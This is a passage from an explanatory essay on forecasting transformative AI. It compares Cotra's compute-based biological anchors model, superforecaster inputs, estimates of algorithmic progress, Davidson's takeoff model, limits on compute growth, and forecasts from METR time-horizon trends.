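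### What the tournament forecasters expected

The same ceiling probably explains why inputs from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament imply a later date for TAI than Cotra's, even though they assume faster algorithmic progress. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaces Cotra's trends with the median answers of the tournament's superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. They expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every 1.6 years. Their answers move the median for TAI from 2050 to about 2090, with a range from 2065 to after 2100.

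They were much more pessimistic about spending and hardware. Their answers imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years and FLOP per dollar every 4.1, so raw compute grows only 1.29x a year. In 2024, by their figures, $35 million at 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If better algorithms can lower the threshold by at most three OOMs, the middle of Cotra's range, a developer still needs 10³² FLOP of raw compute. That is 6.6 OOMs more than in 2024, which would take about sixty years at 1.29x a year, until the mid-2080s.

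By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates showed that the superforecasters' 2024 figures for spending and hardware were too low. One team noted that five of its eight members had used faulty data on chip prices. Good general forecasters evidently did no better than Cotra on hardware and did worse on spending, which affected the result most. The 2090 date comes from running Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs, which gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070. When asked directly, they put that chance at 3.75%.

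### How fast do algorithms improve?

Many of the estimates of algorithmic progress made since 2020 are around 3x a year. Epoch AI uses 3x, with a range from 2x to 6x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three apparently independent figures: a halving of compute requirements every eight months, a guess of 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 3x a year from a study of prices. It argues that these figures agree only by coincidence, because they measure different things. The price study, for instance, starts from what customers pay and removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, so its result may not track the cost of training.

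Some estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* concerns the compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached. Developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's answers, which isn't possible for whoever trains the strongest model. In the example, a rate of 60× a year would have taken developers past 10³⁵ effective FLOP in about 2025, which is a good reason not to use catch-up rates for a milestone nobody has reached.

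*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 6x a year. With raw compute growing 3.6x a year, that rate would bring the date forward from 2031 to about 2029, while 2x would push it back to 2033. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, which fits better with the higher figure. At 3x a year, algorithms would have contributed slightly less than raw compute. The rate of algorithmic progress is the estimate Cotra researched least, and it is still one of the least certain, but a threefold disagreement about it now moves the date by about four years.

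### When AI speeds up its own development

Cotra projected each trend independently of what AI systems could do. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* models the trends and AI's capabilities as affecting one another. In the model, spending on research drives progress in hardware and algorithms, as in economists' growth models, and spending rises as AI becomes more valuable. AI also takes over part of the research before it can do everything.

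Davidson uses two compute thresholds. In the central estimate, training a system that can do all cognitive work takes 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and training one that can do 20% of it takes 10,000 times less. By the time AI can do that 20%, Davidson expects it to speed up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 on conservative assumptions, or 1.8 on more aggressive ones. The speed-up grows as AI takes over more tasks. In simulations, automation cuts the time from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5.

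If the compute threshold for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap between it and the threshold for 20% automation brings full automation *earlier*, because AI good enough to help with research arrives sooner and contributes for longer. In Davidson's model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten the time from 20% to 100% automation by two years delays full automation by three years.

The model originally predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040, and the 2025 update moved the date to 2030. Epoch AI's growth rates, to which Alexander attributes the change, explain a little over half of it, since they alone moved the date to late 2034. The rest came from cutting the threshold from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, on the judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That judgement is a guess about automation and is much harder to check than the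 measured growth rates.

### Objections to the trends

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole model was a wrapper around Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, people can afford to reach any compute threshold, even the one for rerunning evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that Cotra's model was still useful because it calculated *when* the compute would arrive.

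The measured rates mostly support Alexander on the dates that now matter. According to Epoch AI, FLOP per dollar improves 1.35x a year, which is only about an eighth of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Nostalgebraist has a better case for the later part of Cotra's forecast. Once spending is tied to GDP and algorithms have reached their ceiling, cheaper hardware is nearly the only thing that can make the anchors that require the most compute affordable. Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, which Alexander concedes turned out to be the important point.

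Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, criticised Cotra for entering the price of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress as single values. The threshold had a wide distribution, but the dates did not reflect uncertainty about these two inputs, which made the forecast overconfident. Alexander largely agrees, and thinks a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown how much depended on algorithms. Cotra did test different inputs and concluded that the median could plausibly be as early as 2040 or as late as 2080. The measured rates give 2031, which is outside that range. In 2020, a commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* suggested using a broad distribution for algorithmic progress, and Cotra agreed, calling it one of the most important improvements to make.

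### Can compute keep growing?

The 2031 date assumes that raw compute grows 3.6x a year until then, to about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A training run of that size would cost about $90 billion, scaling up from GPT-4.5's $400 million and allowing for cheaper hardware. Cotra expected a company to spend roughly that much in 2040. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on all its computing, and that this spending was growing 4x a year, compared with 3x at OpenAI. The slowdown in spending that Cotra expected after 2025 had not begun.

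Longer training runs will probably be the first source of compute growth to end. Run length has grown 1.4x a year since 2020 and supplied about a third of the growth in training compute. But a developer that spends too long on one run finishes with old chips and old methods, and a competitor that starts later can overtake it. Epoch AI puts the practical limit at about nine months, which frontier runs would reach around 2027. Developers could respond by using more chips at once. If they don't, raw compute in the example grows about 2.6x a year from 2027, which delays the projected date by less than a year.

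A larger obstacle is the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year while the world's total grew 3x. If two companies started with 20% of the total and both growth rates continued, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the total.

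For compute to keep growing 4x a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop otherwise, because constant investment still adds chips every year and the chips keep improving. In an earlier report, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI judged that existing trends could continue until 2030, and named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

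Suppose that runs stop getting longer in 2027 and spending on the largest run stops growing in 2029. Effective compute then grows about 4x a year, from cheaper hardware and better algorithms alone. Developers would still reach 10³⁵ in about 2033, two years later than without the slowdown. For a threshold of 10³⁸, the median of Cotra's long-horizon anchor, the same slowdown moves the date from 2034 to 2038. Both calculations assume that algorithms keep improving 3x a year, which may be too generous because researchers would have less new compute for their experiments.

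## Whether compute is a better yardstick than the calendar

Anyone can make a calendar forecast by extending the trend line on METR's chart of time horizons. A forecaster who uses FLOP instead relies on three claims. The first is that capability follows effective compute more closely than it follows the date. The second is that compute gives warning of when a trend will speed up or slow down. The third is that splitting the forecast into parts lets people find where they disagree and replace one estimate while keeping the rest. The evidence for the first claim is weaker than one might expect.

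### Predicting benchmarks from compute and from dates

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts based on training compute with forecasts based on release date. They took 38 language models with scores on six public benchmarks and sorted them by release date into four groups. They fitted each forecasting method to the earliest group and predicted the next group's scores, then added that group to the data and predicted the one after. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a summary of a model's results across benchmarks or its Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer.

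| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error from compute | Typical error from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the benchmark summary | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

These errors are in percentage points and cover only frontier models, meaning models that beat everything earlier or smaller. Release date had the smaller error on both indirect routes, and compute was only very slightly better on the direct one. Few models count as frontier, so the figures are noisy. Across all 38 models, compute did clearly better, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for release date. That makes sense because companies release small, cheap models alongside large ones, so models with similar release dates can differ widely in size.

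But the compute measure in this comparison did not account for better algorithms. It was the compute used for pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), scaled down to the smallest amount that would reach the same loss according to the Chinchilla scaling law. So Pimpale and colleagues did not test *effective* compute, which is what the claim is about. They suspect that release date predicts well because it tracks both compute and algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve at a constant rate, the logarithm of effective compute is the logarithm of raw compute plus a constant times the year. A forecaster who is free to choose that constant can always fit past data at least as well with effective compute as with raw compute or the year alone.

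Effective compute can't be defined without some measure of capability, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, because "more efficient" means reaching the same capability with fewer FLOP. If a forecaster infers the efficiency gain from the capabilities it is supposed to explain, the claim that effective compute explains those capabilities is partly true by definition.

A change of pace is a more useful test. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. Anyone extending the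 earlier trend by date would have missed the speedup. Extending it by raw compute would not have helped much, if *METR Time Horizons* is right that RL raised capabilities while using only a fraction of total training compute. A forecaster can count the speedup as faster algorithmic progress, but only after seeing it.

The jump was also uneven. Epoch AI found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, where models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, perhaps because recent RL had not focused on such conditions. In November 2026 the blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025, and each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once. This looks more like two companies adopting a technique at different times than like something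 one could predict from the calendar or an industry-wide compute trend.

### When compute slows down

The second claim is easier to defend, since a calendar trend doesn't account for a shortage of chips or money. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculate how a slowdown would affect METR's trend.

Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and the rate of algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. New ideas may get harder to find, so experimental compute has to keep growing for algorithms to keep improving at a steady rate. If training and experimental compute are fixed shares of the research budget, and if time horizons and compute have both grown exponentially, it follows that

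growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of time horizons. The slowdown would be smaller if algorithms improved threefold a year regardless of the chip supply.

To estimate the constant, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. They then used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, models reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If models must succeed 80% of the time rather than half the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth.

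OpenAI's compute and AI time horizons both rose in nearly straight lines on a logarithmic chart between 2018 and 2025, but so did many other things, so the shared trend cannot show that one caused the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use nearly the same algorithms. Within each family, time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, over about four orders of magnitude. The relationship flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not consider the evidence decisive. The comparison also tests only the role of training compute. The theory still assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress, which rules out by construction a future in which AI researchers speed up algorithms without more chips.

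Later data fit the proportional rule poorly. Time horizons that double every seven months grow 3.3x a year, and OpenAI's research compute grew at almost the same rate. But by November 2026 METR's doubling time was about 3.6 months, or 10x a year, so the rule would require research compute to grow about 10x a year too. Anthropic's spending on computing was growing 4x a year, which buys perhaps 5x more FLOP each year once cheaper hardware is included. Something besides the quantity of compute must have contributed to the faster growth, whether that was RL, help from AI itself or a change in what METR measures.

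Governments considering limits on compute need a forecasting model based on compute, because a calendar trend gives the same forecast with or without a limit. Whitfill and colleagues offer a web tool that converts any path of compute over time into a forecast of time horizons. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to simulate the leading model's training run explicitly, partly to estimate how policies that reduce compute would affect progress.

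The answers depend heavily on what else drives research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With labour fixed, halving research compute slows progress by 27%. If AI also doubles effective research labour, progress is about 7% faster than before the cut. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, the extra labour would make no difference. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute. Tadepalli therefore favours limits on research compute.

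### Splitting the question

Cotra's forecast shows why it helps to split a forecast into separate assumptions. When it proved too slow, Alexander could point to the rate of algorithmic progress as the source of the error, whereas a missed forecast based on extending a trend line would have shown only that the slope was different. Anyone who accepted Cotra's threshold could then put in a better rate and get a new date. People who think the threshold is wrong can change it and keep the rest.

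Growth in compute and algorithmic progress are less separate than the arithmetic suggests, though. If experiments drive algorithmic progress, a shortage of chips slows both. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes another connection, that many algorithmic improvements help more at larger scales. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵, so a developer who stopped scaling up too early would miss the larger gain.

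Suppose a forecaster expects 0.56 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of progress a year from compute and 0.48 from algorithms, and a milestone needs 11.5 OOMs. The wait is 11 years, or nearly 17 if both rates turn out a third lower. If each rate has a 20% chance of being that low, the 17-year wait has a 4% chance when the two are independent, but a 20% chance if algorithms slow down whenever compute does. Forecasters who multiply separate distributions for the two rates will usually underestimate the chance of late dates.

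Errors about the past tend to cancel instead. If an outsider overestimates a model's training compute by a factor of three, they will estimate the gain from its algorithms at a third of its true size, and still get its effective compute right. This matters because developers rarely publish their training compute, which is partly why Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to forecast agent benchmarks.

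### Can one number stand for training?

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* makes a more basic objection than any of these. He expected developers to reach general intelligence through methods nobody had yet invented, and saw no way to infer how much compute those methods would need from how much current ones use. In the essay, an imagined spokesman for Open Philanthropy replies that the model already accounts for this by halving the compute requirement every two or three years. Yudkowsky treats that rate as one more number that Cotra could adjust until the answer looked reasonable.

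In the retrospective, Alexander attributes the forecast's error to the rate itself, which partly supports the spokesman because a forecaster can correct a rate without giving up the model. A single rate can account for a new method that reduces the compute needed for the same kind of training, but it works less well when a method changes which FLOP matter, as reasoning models did in two ways.

One factor was reinforcement learning (RL). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published internal figures on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The index scores come from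 different test set-ups, but that can't easily explain why the model with the worse loss scored 12 points higher.

The other was the compute that a model uses while it runs. A model may solve problems in an hour of thinking that it can't solve in a minute, but its training compute is the same either way. Epoch AI notes that developers expanded this kind of compute and RL over the same few months, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

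Total training compute also hides changes in how that compute is divided among types of training. If RL takes up 1% of the budget, a developer can raise it tenfold and increase the total by only 9%. Another tenfold increase almost doubles the total, and after that RL can't grow much faster than the whole budget. A forecaster who tracks only the total would see capabilities accelerate for no apparent reason and then slow down, but could have roughly predicted both changes by tracking RL separately. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts use effective compute, wrote in August 2026 that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

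There is also no obviously better single number. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers track pretraining loss, which reflects both compute and algorithms. Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell about seven times faster from February 2026 than it had before, but measured capabilities did not accelerate to match.

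A commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* the unexciting explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, loss stopped improving while capability rose, and then improved faster than capability. Yudkowsky commented on the published curve that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Compute thresholds have the same problem, because knowing how much compute developers have used is useful only to someone who knows how much the milestone requires.

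### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Kaplan also said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that the 10²⁶ figure includes RL. A reply there points out that Kaplan said "most", so the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent gains in capability, but he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

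To compare 10²⁶ FLOP with Cotra's thresholds, one has to convert it into 2020 terms, by multiplying by six years of algorithmic progress:

- at 3x a year, 10²⁶ × 3⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP
- at 6x a year, 10²⁶ × 6⁶ ≈ 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP

The lower figure is a little above the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, and the higher one is half the median of the short-horizon anchor. Both are far below 10³⁵, roughly the median of the whole distribution. The choice of rate moves the result by 1.8 OOMs, while raw compute rose by only 2.5 OOMs between GPT-3 and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. So a forecaster who knew exactly how many FLOP Anthropic used could still be very unsure how far along Cotra's scale its models are.

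The statement does provide a check on the rate of algorithmic progress. Growth of 3.6x a year from GPT-3 would put the largest run of 2026 at about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a Claude model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP is as capable as a model from that larger run with algorithms that had improved 3x a year, then Anthropic's algorithms must have improved about 4.1x a year since 2020. The rate must have been higher for models that used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The assumption of equal capability is generous, but the result supports estimates above 3x.

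Algorithmic progress makes raw compute a less reliable yardstick, which is a problem for regulators in particular. As backslashN notes, proposals for international agreements often depend on monitoring the large computing clusters that dangerous models are supposed to need. If better algorithms keep lowering the compute required, smaller, unmonitored clusters will eventually be enough to train such models. A legal threshold fixed in FLOP lets more capable models through each year.

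### What the calendar does well

The calendar method requires no guesses about secret training runs, and it has produced forecasts that people can check within months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, as of November 2026, time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and doubling every seven months would have raised it to only about seven hours by November 2026, so the old calendar trend did badly too.

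Extending the new trend from 27 hours gives a one-month time horizon (167 working hours) in about September 2027. Whitfill and colleagues projected 2029 without a compute slowdown and 2033 with one. If the faster trend holds, models will pass that milestone before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins, and modeling when compute will slow adds little to forecasts of milestones that arrive before it does.

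Cotra herself used time horizons when she made predictions for 2026. In January the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she explains that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below 40. Within two months, after METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she considered her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

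The November figure of 27 hours is closer to her first forecast than to her second, but METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so this does not show that her first forecast was right. Even in February, the measurement for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the old test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

Cotra also doubted that the scale would keep its meaning. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, but a project that takes one programmer months often consists of jobs lasting a few weeks each. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself, and its measured time horizon could rise sharply without a comparable change in ability. She expected this to work only partly, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might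 take two months.
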